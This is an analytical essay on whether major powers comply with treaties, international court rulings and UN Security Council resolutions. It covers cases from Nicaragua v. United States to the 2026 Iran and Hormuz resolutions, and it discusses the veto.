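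Open withdrawal makes sense for a state that would rather have no treaty at all. George W. Bush, for example, withdrew from the ABM Treaty because he wanted missile defences more than he wanted the treaty. Without an exit clause, the United States might never have signed it, or might have stopped complying anyway, since nobody could have forced it to stay.

Exit terms can still delay a major power's withdrawal. The United States observed the notice period in each of the exits listed above, and also the waiting period in its first exit from the Paris Agreement, although no one could have forced it to. Russia's record is worse, because it stopped carrying out the conventional forces treaty and much of New START without withdrawing from either.

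Easy exit may do the most harm while a treaty is still in force, because governments that know a rival can leave at short notice have reason to keep the means to rearm. New START limited launchers in storage as well as deployed ones to make a sudden expansion harder, yet the United States and Russia each kept enough spare warheads to nearly double their deployed forces. They would have kept some of these warheads anyway, since each side also had to allow for cheating and for the treaty's fixed end date.

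## Do major powers obey international courts?

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016) the day before an international tribunal ruled on China's claims in the South China Sea. He claimed that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. This is hard to disprove because it depends on the government's own view. If a government complies, Allison can reply that it did not think its sovereignty or security was at stake. A fairer test is what each government did after losing, including anything it did years later or without calling it compliance.

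### How a major power ends up in court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, but they may have done so decades before the dispute arose. Hundreds of treaties contain a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, according to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026). Ukraine could sue Russia under the Genocide Convention in 2022 because the Soviet Union had dropped its reservation to the convention's ICJ clause in 1989, though China and the United States have kept their reservations. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea goes further by requiring member states to accept binding rulings on most disputes, although they may exclude a few subjects, such as sea boundaries and military activities.

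A government sued in this way by a rival usually argues that its consent to the court's jurisdiction does not cover the case. The court decides whether it does. A major power that loses this argument may refuse to take part, but under the ICJ's rules the case continues without it.

Article 94 of the UN Charter requires every UN member to comply with ICJ decisions in its own cases. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or order measures. The Council can therefore decline to act even if nobody uses a veto. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used this power. The ICJ judge Julia Sebutinde describes enforcement as a political process and says the Council is unlikely to step in unless the breach threatens international peace.

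### Nicaragua v. United States

In early 1984, mines laid by the CIA damaged ships in Nicaragua's harbours. The Reagan administration was also arming the Contras, rebels who were fighting the country's left-wing Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ on 9 April, relying on a 1946 declaration in which the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Three days earlier, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes from that declaration with immediate effect, but the declaration required six months' notice.

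The International Court of Justice ruled in November 1984 that it had jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against the United States, and the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985. Later that year, the United States gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The court's June 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and ordered it to stop and to pay reparations.

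The United States did not comply with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua. In October 1986, Reagan signed a law that gave the Contras new aid, and Nicaragua invoked Article 94 of the UN Charter at the Security Council. Allison writes that the United States vetoed six resolutions ordering it to comply, but the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists only two vetoes on Nicaragua after the judgment, on 31 July and 28 October. Both vetoed drafts had eleven votes in favour and three abstentions.

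The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986) covers the October debate. The American ambassador argued that the court had no jurisdiction, so its ruling had no legal force. Britain abstained because it believed Nicaragua had largely brought its troubles on itself, but it did not challenge the draft on legal grounds. China voted in favour and said that the countries concerned should respect the judgment, though it took the opposite position thirty years later when a ruling went against it.

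The case ended after the Sandinistas lost an election in 1990. The new government dropped its claim for reparations in September 1991, before the court had fixed an amount. In *Can China Really Ignore International Law?*, a reply to Allison in The National Interest, the Philippine political scientist Richard Heydarian counts the result as a form of compliance. Washington refused to pay the $370.2 million that Nicaragua had claimed but later gave the country a larger aid package. This stretches the meaning of compliance, because the United States gave the money to a government it liked after the Sandinistas, who had won the case, lost power.

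The US mining of Nicaragua's harbors stopped, but the ICJ probably deserves little of the credit. The court ordered an end to it on 10 May 1984. According to History News Network, the US Senate had already voted in April to cut off its funding, after an outcry from American allies and senators in Reagan's own party.

### Foreigners on death row

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations has an optional protocol that lets its members sue one another at the ICJ. The United States used it against Iran in 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. Paraguay, Germany and Mexico later used it against the United States, because American police had arrested their citizens without telling them that they could contact a consulate. In the cases brought by Paraguay and Germany, the ICJ told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to delay an execution until it had ruled.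 The State Department passed the orders on to the governors of Virginia and Arizona, who let the executions go ahead.

Mexico's case, *Avena*, concerned 51 prisoners sentenced to death. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that American courts must review their convictions and sentences to see whether the lack of consular help had harmed the prisoners. President George W. Bush told the state courts in 2005 to carry out the ruling. That year he also withdrew the United States from the optional protocol. This stopped further suits against it but, as Koplow points out, also prevented it from suing to protect Americans abroad.

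Texas refused to reopen the case of one of the prisoners, José Medellín. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the *Avena* ruling bound the United States under international law. But it held that American courts could not enforce the ruling unless Congress passed a law allowing them to, and that the president could not order the states to comply. Under Article 94 of the Charter, the only remedy for defiance was an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States had kept its veto, so the majority doubted that the Senate had meant ICJ rulings to take effect automatically.

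Texas executed Medellín that August. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to delay the execution of another of the 51, Humberto Leal García, while Congress considered a bill, and Texas executed him hours later, according to *Protecting the Court's Institutional Interests*. But Oklahoma had spared a Mexican prisoner in 2004, and its governor cited the ICJ's ruling among the reasons.

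Allison's explanation does not fit *Avena* well. The ruling did not endanger national security, and the president wanted to obey it. The United States failed to comply because its constitution left the decision to state officials who had little interest in how foreign governments treated American prisoners. That is no excuse under international law, but it is a different problem from a great power's contempt for courts.

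### China and the South China Sea

The Philippines sued China in 2013 under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. China had excluded disputes over sea boundaries, and no tribunal under the convention can decide who owns an island. So the Philippines asked narrower questions, such as whether particular reefs could give any state rights over the surrounding sea. China refused to take part. Allison attributes the ruling to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but Heydarian notes that it was only the registry for a separate arbitral tribunal.

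On 12 July 2016, the tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had acted unlawfully by keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef. The reef lies in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing and drilling.

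China called the award null and void. Fortune (2016) reported that the Foreign Ministry had a detailed rebuttal ready. According to China-US Focus, Chinese diplomats had already sought support from friendly governments such as Russia and Cambodia. A year later, The Diplomat (2017) found that China had calmly carried on, pressing its claims as far south as Indonesia's economic zone. Many Western analysts had expected it to react with rage and then worry about its reputation.

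The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, made this easier by setting the award aside in return for better relations. After he visited Beijing in October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal. For a time, China did what one part of the award required, but as a favour it could take back. It later resumed blocking access, and in September 2025 it declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

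Relations worsened after Duterte left office in 2022. Chinese coast guard ships fired water cannon at boats supplying a Philippine outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, which the tribunal had placed in the Philippines' economic zone. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash there in June 2024. A month later the two governments agreed on a temporary arrangement for supply trips that avoided mentioning the award. In 2026 the Philippines chaired ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and made one of its priorities a code of conduct for the sea, which ASEAN and China had first promised to work towards in 2002.

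The award has had more effect on other governments than on China. In 2020 the United States endorsed its main findings and was more explicit than before about which Chinese claims it considered unlawful. That gives the Philippines a clearer legal basis for asking allies for help, but China still has its bases and far more ships than the Philippines.

### Russia, a Greenpeace ship and Ukraine

In September 2013, Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, after activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform. It detained all 30 people on board. The Netherlands sued under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the treaty's permanent tribunal in Hamburg ordered Russia to release the ship and crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million. Russia rejected the tribunal's jurisdiction and did not take part in the proceedings. Yet the Russian parliament passed an amnesty in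 December that covered the crew, and Russia let the ship leave the following summer.

Heydarian calls this informal compliance. The order may not have caused the release, since the same amnesty freed other well-known prisoners just before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics. The later settlement is better evidence of compliance. Arbitrators ruled in 2015 that the seizure was unlawful and in 2017 set compensation at about €5.4 million. Russia was still refusing to pay when Allison cited the case in 2016. In 2019 it settled with the Netherlands for €2.7 million, half the award, which let it avoid openly obeying the arbitrators.

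Russia conceded nothing comparable over Ukraine. It had justified its invasion in February 2022 partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas region. Ukraine denied this and asked the ICJ to rule that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to invade. On 16 March, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued. The Kremlin dismissed the order the next day, saying that both sides would have to consent. Gapsa (2022) was surprised that the judges did not also require Russia to report regularly, as they had required Myanmar to do in another genocide case, and suggested that they expected Russia to disobey.

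But Russia did send lawyers to contest the court's jurisdiction, and in February 2024 they largely won. The judges held that the Genocide Convention did not cover Ukraine's claims about the invasion itself and left open only whether Ukraine had committed genocide. Völkerrechtsblog's *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end* argues that the order to suspend military operations probably lapsed at that point. By then Russia had disobeyed the order for almost two years, and the invasion remained unlawful under the UN Charter.

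### Late and disguised compliance

Some older cases also count against Allison's claim. In 1953, the ICJ awarded the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets in the English Channel, to Britain, and France accepted the loss. The dispute was about sovereignty, but France had agreed to submit it to the court, and the islets were worth little.

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory. France boycotted the proceedings, continued testing and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In 1974, it announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The court treated the announcement as legally binding and closed the case. France kept its word and moved its tests underground, but it was already preparing to do so, which makes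 it hard to know how much the lawsuit mattered.

The British case Allison cites has also changed since he wrote. In 2015, a tribunal ruled that Britain had broken the law of the sea by declaring a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims. Britain left the reserve in place, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand sovereignty over the islands to Mauritius. Signing alone did not transfer sovereignty, and the treaty would let Britain keep control of the military base on Diego Garcia for 99 years.

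Allison is right that major powers at first reject international court rulings against them, and do not give up a war or a strategic position because judges tell them to. But he is wrong to treat the first refusal as final. Governments have later released prisoners, paid money or changed a policy when they had little to lose and could describe the move as something other than compliance.

Overall, states comply more often than these cases suggest. A 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, which Garay and colleagues cite, found only four judgments that states had openly defied. Of the four, *Nicaragua* was the only one in which a permanent member lost. Another 2004 study found full compliance with 80 per cent of decisions from 1946 to 1987 and 60 per cent from 1987 to 2004. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon 2008) judged that states had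 complied substantially but imperfectly with almost all decisions.

These averages are weak evidence about major powers, which are seldom the losing party. Many of the successes are boundary rulings between smaller states, such as Benin and Niger or Indonesia and Malaysia. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* records that both sides complied with these rulings.

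States obey interim orders less often than final judgments, probably because interim orders tend to come in the middle of a conflict. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts compliance with them since 2001 at around 50 per cent. Every state that the ICJ has told to report on its compliance has filed a report. Under a rule in force since February 2026, the court will normally publish these reports. Publication may embarrass a government that has done nothing, but it adds no penalty.

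### Retaliation in trade disputes

Unlike the ICJ, the World Trade Organization (WTO) can permit a winning state to retaliate. Members accept the WTO's jurisdiction when they join, and if the loser does not comply with a ruling, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an amount that matches the harm.

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The European Union and seven other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) challenged them, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU was ready to impose tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports and had chosen products from politically important states, such as Florida's oranges. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, saying that they had served their purpose. American manufacturers that used steel had also lobbied against them,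 but the timing suggests that the EU's threat influenced his decision. The tariffs had protected American steelmakers for 21 months, and the United States owed no compensation for that period.

The same threat is much weaker when a small state makes it. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. The islands buy too little from the United States for that to hurt, and the United States kept its restrictions. Brazil, a larger economy, won a case over American cotton subsidies. The United States kept many of the subsidies but paid Brazil hundreds of millions of dollars not to retaliate.

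The United States eventually disabled the system by refusing to let the WTO appoint new members to its Appellate Body, which it complained had exceeded its powers, for example by treating its own past rulings as precedents. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case, so a government that loses before a WTO panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 that its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium were not justified by national security. It argued that the WTO had no authority to judge American security, much as Allison would have predicted. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute appeals procedure, but the United States has not joined it.

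Garay and colleagues argue that every state has a legal interest in seeing ICJ judgments obeyed, so any state, not only the winner, should be free to take countermeasures against a government that defies one. A group of large economies could then act on behalf of a country like Nicaragua. They would have a legal justification, but they would still have to face the consequences of confronting a major power. If the proposal worked, it could also provoke the kind of response the WTO met, since a state that fears effective penalties can withdraw its consent to the court's jurisdiction, as the United States did after *Nicaragua* and *Avena*.

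## When is a Security Council resolution legally binding?

Every state that joins the UN agrees, under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". The Council, unlike an international court, can therefore bind members without their separate consent, even those that voted against a decision or had no vote. But resolutions also contain recommendations and appeals, which are not binding, so governments often disagree about what a resolution requires of them.

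### From the Charter to an obligation

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first find under Article 39 that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, and the Council has read them broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a threat to international peace.

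After such a finding, the Council may make recommendations or binding decisions. Under Article 41, it can order all UN members to take measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. Before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, it imposed mandatory sanctions only on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, but fifteen sanctions regimes are now in place, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the Security Council thinks such measures would not be enough, Article 42 lets it turn to military force without trying sanctions first.

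Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. This mattered in 1992, when Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya relied on a 1971 aviation treaty that let a state prosecute suspects itself instead of extraditing them. In January the Council had only urged Libya to respond to the request, and in March Libya sued both countries at the ICJ. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council, with Britain and the United States voting in favour, decided under Chapter VII that Libya must comply and imposed sanctions. The court refused to grant Libya interim protection because the Council's decision appeared to override any rights Libya had under the aviation treaty.

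Article 103 is less effective against rights that courts treat as constitutional. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a Security Council committee had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda. Kadi had not been able to see or answer the evidence against him. The court said it was reviewing only EU law, but if the EU had not replaced the measure, its governments would have had to choose between obeying the court and obeying the Security Council.

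### The Namibia test

The International Court of Justice (1971) concluded that a Security Council resolution can bind states without citing Chapter VII, although diplomats sometimes assume otherwise. Its advisory opinion concerned Namibia, which South Africa had governed under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1969 the Security Council twice called upon it to leave, the second time setting a deadline of 4 October. Resolution 276 of 1970 declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with it that were inconsistent with this finding. None of these resolutions cited Chapter VII.

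The court found no support in the Charter for limiting Article 25 to Chapter VII. The article refers to the Council's decisions in general and appears in the part of the Charter that describes the Council's functions. Article 25 would be superfluous if it applied only to enforcement measures, because Articles 48 and 49, in Chapter VII, already oblige members to carry out those measures.

The court also had to answer the objection that the Council had merely appealed to states. It replied that the effect of a resolution depends on what the Council intended, which readers must work out case by case from:

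- the words of the resolution
- the discussions that led to it
- the Charter provisions it invokes
- any other circumstances that help to show its legal effect.

In the preamble to the second resolution of 1969, the Council had mentioned its responsibility to secure members' strict compliance with their obligations under Article 25. The court concluded that the paragraphs beginning "calls upon" were binding. South Africa therefore had to withdraw, and other UN members had to treat its presence as illegal.

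The Namibia test has always been open to challenge. An advisory opinion does not itself bind states, and later in 1971 Britain told the Security Council that the Council could bind members only after making a finding under Article 39. The court also did not rank its four factors, so a government can emphasise whichever one suits it.

Most arguments begin with the verb:

| Verb | Usual effect | Example |
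|---|---|---|
| Decides | Binding, if the Council is telling states what they must do | The order to Libya in March 1992 |
| Demands | Disputed, but probably binding in most cases | The Gaza ceasefire resolution of 2024 |
| Calls upon | Usually a recommendation, but binding if the context shows that intention | The Namibia resolutions |
| Urges | A recommendation | The appeal to Libya in January 1992 |

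### The Gaza ceasefire resolution

On 25 March 2024, the Council adopted resolution 2728 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The resolution demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan, about two weeks, and the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages. It did not cite Chapter VII, and it used the word "demands" for the ceasefire instead of "decides".

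The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza for Month of Ramadan* (2024) records that the American ambassador called the resolution "non-binding". Reporters challenged the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, about this the next day. According to Rev's transcript, *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 3/26/24* (2024), Miller said that the resolution imposed no new obligations on the parties, unlike one that ordered sanctions, but that it "carries weight" and "should be implemented". When a reporter asked why the United States had vetoed earlier drafts if they were not binding, Miller said the United States wanted the resolutions that passed to reflect its policy.

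China disagreed with the American view that the resolution was non-binding. In *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN*, Zhang (2024) told the Council that "Security Council resolutions are binding" and called on the parties to meet their obligations under the Charter. Russia also rejected the American view, according to JNS's *Russia, China reject Washington's view that UN resolution is non-binding* (2024). In the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, deputy spokesman Farhan Haq said all Council resolutions are international law and are "as binding as international law is".

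The resolution's supporters disagreed about whether it was binding. Mozambique's ambassador, who had introduced the draft, said that all Council resolutions are binding, according to the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq. South Korea's ambassador, who had also voted in favour, thought this one might not be, because it did not use the word "decide" or invoke Chapter VII. Yemen's ambassador, speaking for the Arab states, hoped it would lead to "a binding resolution".

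Under the Namibia test, both sides overstated their case. The claim that every resolution is binding does not allow for resolutions that only make recommendations, while the South Korean argument relies on formulas that the court held unnecessary.

The legal scholar Hannah Birkenkötter makes a better case that the ceasefire demand was binding in *Why Today’s UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). If "calls upon" could bind South Africa, she argues, "demands" should be at least as strong. The Council also has a good reason not to "decide" on a ceasefire, because it uses that verb for things it can bring about, such as sending observers, and it cannot end the fighting itself. Birkenkötter thinks the resolution also bound Hamas, which is not a UN member. In a later opinion on Kosovo, the ICJ accepted that the Council can create obligations for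 actors other than states, and a demand to free the hostages made sense only if the Council was addressing the group that held them.

The 1987 resolution that demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq supports both sides of this argument. In it, the Council found a breach of the peace and cited Articles 39 and 40, which are in Chapter VII. This shows that "demands" is a normal word for a binding ceasefire order, but also that the Council could have made its intention much clearer in Resolution 2728 in 2024. That resolution contained no finding of a threat to the peace, although Mozambique's ambassador described the situation as one, so it would fail the stricter test that Britain proposed in 1971. Under the ICJ's test, the demand was probably binding. By denying that it was binding, the United States could let the resolution pass without conceding that Israel had a legal duty to stop fighting.

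### The resolution on Iran's strikes

Two years later, the same verb appeared in a resolution that the United States supported. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which struck back at Israel and at countries in the region that hosted American bases. Bahrain drafted the resolution on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan. The Council adopted it on 11 March by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026).

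The text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* (2026) names neither Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, nor Chapter VII. In it the Council:

- determined that Iran's attacks on seven Arab states breached international law and were a serious threat to international peace and security
- demanded that Iran stop these attacks immediately, and stop threatening its neighbours
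- called upon Iran to obey international law, including the law protecting civilians in war, and to refrain from interfering with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

The Council used "decides" only in the last paragraph, where it decided to "remain actively seized of the matter", meaning it would keep the subject on its agenda.

These demands would be doubtful or non-binding by the reasoning South Korea and the United States used in 2024. *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (Safia Southey, Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out the American inconsistency. China's position was also awkward, because its 2024 statement that Council resolutions are binding would apply equally to one on which it had abstained.

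Southey thinks the resolution on Iran is binding. She cites another scholar's argument that states treated a 2006 resolution on North Korea's missile tests as binding, although the Council used the word "demands" and did not invoke Chapter VII. The case is stronger than it was for Gaza, because this time the Council found a threat to peace in terms close to those of Article 39. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, but Southey notes that this adds nothing to its legal force.

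Her main objection is that the Council judged Iran's strikes without mentioning the American and Israeli attack that came before them. Iran claimed self-defence, and nobody can assess such a claim without considering what the state was responding to. The objection is weaker where Iran deliberately hit civilian targets, since self-defence does not excuse that.

Russia offered a rival draft that named no country and urged all parties to stop fighting, but it received only four votes. Even if the Council had adopted it, the word "urges" would probably have placed no new legal duty on the United States and Israel, while Iran faced a demand.

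### The Council as lawmaker

Most binding resolutions deal with a particular conflict or country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council also began making general rules for all states. On 28 September it unanimously adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. It decided that every state must make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven, and it set no end date for these duties.

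Many of the rules came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified, too few to bring it into force. The Council made the treaty's main provisions binding on all 189 UN members 17 days after the attacks.

Resolution 1540 of April 2004 dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Existing treaties mainly covered what governments themselves did, but a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Council decided that states must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain such weapons. It also decided that states must pass and enforce laws against this and control their exports and dangerous materials. It used milder language for reporting, and only called upon states to report on what they had done.

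Critics say that the Charter's founders gave the Council police powers for specific emergencies, and that general rules should come from treaties. Defenders reply that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and that Article 41 gives only examples of the measures the Council may order. The Council also described terrorism and the spread of these weapons as threats without tying its findings to one country. The defenders have a reasonable case on the text alone.

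The objection about consent is harder to answer. A state can refuse to join a treaty or join with a reservation, and its parliament can usually debate the text first. But in resolutions 1373 and 1540, fifteen governments made law for all the others. Each permanent member could also use its veto to keep out rules it disliked and later to block the repeal of rules it wanted. Resolution 1540 did not require the permanent members to give up any of their nuclear weapons.

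India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objected to the Council acting as a legislature. The Council held a public debate before the vote and added a clause to resolution 1540 saying that it did not change anyone's rights or duties under existing weapons treaties. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the final text.

The Council acted quickly, but it did not define terrorism in resolution 1373, so governments could use the new laws against political opponents. Treaty negotiators might have insisted on a definition, but UN members have been arguing over one for decades, and the treaty might never have been finished. The Council has made such general rules only occasionally since then, as in 2014, when it required states to criminalize traveling abroad to join a terrorist group.

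### Obligation without an army

The Charter's founders expected the Council to have armed forces to call on. Under Article 43, all members promised to make forces available to it on terms to be set in special agreements, which were to follow "as soon as possible". Under Article 45, members were to keep some air force units ready for urgent action. A committee of the permanent members' military chiefs was to direct the forces.

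No state has ever concluded such an agreement. When the five powers' military representatives discussed the forces in 1947, the Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equally, while the others wanted to allow different kinds of contributions. They also disagreed about the size of the force and where to base it.

The Council therefore authorises willing states to use "all necessary means", which governments understand to include military force. In November 1990 it authorised states helping Kuwait to use such means if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991, and an American-led coalition did so. In 2011 it authorised force in Libya, and NATO carried out the operation. Germany had abstained in the vote and did not join the bombing. Staying out breached no obligation, because states may decline an authorisation to use force, although they must apply the sanctions that the Council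 orders.

Bahrain's attempt to follow up the resolution on Iran shows how much governments care about this wording. Iran was attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the oil the world consumes. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) traces the negotiations. In the first draft, dated 21 March, Bahrain invoked Chapter VII and proposed to authorise "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. After China and Russia objected, Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation. France wanted to limit it to defence, so Bahrain changed the phrase to "all defensive means necessary". In the last version, Bahrain dropped the authorisation and only "strongly encouraged" states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships.

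China and Russia vetoed even this version on 7 April, arguing that governments could still read it as approval for using force. Their concern is understandable, since a state that wants to fight may treat ambiguous wording as permission. But the first draft would not have obliged any state to send a ship either. President Trump had called for a multinational naval force, but several American allies, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, were hesitant, and some allies said they would not help reopen the strait by force.

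## What can the Security Council do when a permanent member is the problem?

China and Russia vetoed the last Hormuz draft although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A permanent member can even veto a draft about its own war, with one narrow exception that states have mostly ignored.

### A condition of founding the UN

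At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed that any permanent member of the new Security Council could veto non-procedural decisions. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) traces their reasons. Any member of the League of Nations Council could block action, which led to deadlock, and the United States never joined the League. The founders of the UN wanted a body that could overrule small states but that the strongest states would still join. The major powers also refused to let other governments commit their armed forces. In a joint statement, they said that nobody could expect them to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

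Smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference, where governments completed the Charter. They argued that it violated the equality of states and would preserve the power relations of 1945. Some objected especially to letting it block the peaceful settlement of disputes. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. The final Charter kept the veto, including over peaceful settlement.

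### Who has used the veto

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025. Permanent members blocked three more drafts in the first ten months of 2026. China and Russia both vetoed drafts on Hormuz and on a panel of experts for Iran, and Russia alone vetoed one on Western Sahara, bringing the total to 325 vetoes.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to the end of 2025 | January–October 2026 | Total | Of these, on UN membership |
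|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | 3 | 158 | 51 |
| United States | 94 | 0 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The table adds up to 323 because it leaves out two vetoes from private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General. The minutes do not record who cast them, although the Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged one each. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) also omits these two, so it reaches 320 only in April 2026, after the Hormuz vote. Global Policy Forum mentions another 43 vetoes against candidates for Secretary-General, all in closed sessions. A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft otherwise had enough votes to pass, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains.

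Veto totals overstate how often the Soviet Union blocked action on questions of war and peace because they include votes on membership applications. Sievers and Daws (2025) point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that the Soviet Union vetoed some applications several times, mostly before 1962, because it thought the West was unfairly keeping out Eastern European states. Without the membership votes, Russia and the Soviet Union have cast 107 vetoes and the United States 87.

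The United States did not need the veto in the UN's first two decades, when most members leaned towards the West. It cast its first in March 1970, after dozens of former colonies had joined, and has since used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. In the 1990s, vetoes blocked only ten drafts, the fewest of any decade. They blocked about 1.2 drafts a year between 1990 and 2014, and 3.7 a year between 2015 and 2024. Since 2007, China has vetoed only alongside Russia. France and the United Kingdom have cast no veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

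Permanent members now use the veto mainly to protect their allies. Vetoes blocked 58 draft resolutions between 2000 and September 2025. Nineteen of these concerned Israel and the Palestinians, and the United States vetoed 17 of them. Another 18 concerned the war in Syria, and Russia, which backed the Syrian government until it fell in 2024, vetoed them all.

### Wars without the Council's approval

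The Charter allows states to use force in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. Permanent members have repeatedly gone to war without that authorisation and then vetoed criticism. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* lists French and British vetoes over Suez in 1956, Soviet vetoes over Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and American vetoes over Grenada and Nicaragua.

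In March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Council had demanded an end to the repression but had not authorised force. NATO did not ask it to, because Russia and possibly China would have vetoed the request. Britain argued that states could lawfully use force as a last resort to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. The Charter contains no such exception, and the United States avoided endorsing one.

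Two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, the Council voted on a Russian draft demanding that it stop. The draft failed by twelve votes to three, so the permanent members in NATO did not need their vetoes. That June, the Council set up a UN administration in Kosovo and authorised a NATO-led force to keep the peace there, without approving the bombing. NATO's members faced few consequences for bypassing the Council. Yugoslavia sued ten of them at the ICJ, which found that it had no jurisdiction, and Russia temporarily suspended its cooperation with NATO. Putin later cited the West's treatment of Kosovo to defend Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

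The American and British case for invading Iraq in March 2003 relied on earlier Security Council resolutions. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to free Kuwait, and in 1991 it had made the ceasefire depend on Iraq's disarmament. In November 2002 it found Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments argued that this breach revived the 1990 authorisation. But when the Council adopted the 2002 resolution, their ambassadors had assured it that the text contained no "automaticity", meaning it did not by itself permit an attack.

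The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution on Iraq in 2003 but withdrew the draft after France threatened to veto it. The Council never condemned the invasion, and in May 2003 it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. Other governments could still withhold their help. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. Allies had covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, cost the United States. They paid only a small part of the costs in 2003 and after. The lack of UN approval explains only some of this difference, because many allies also thought the 2003 war unwise.

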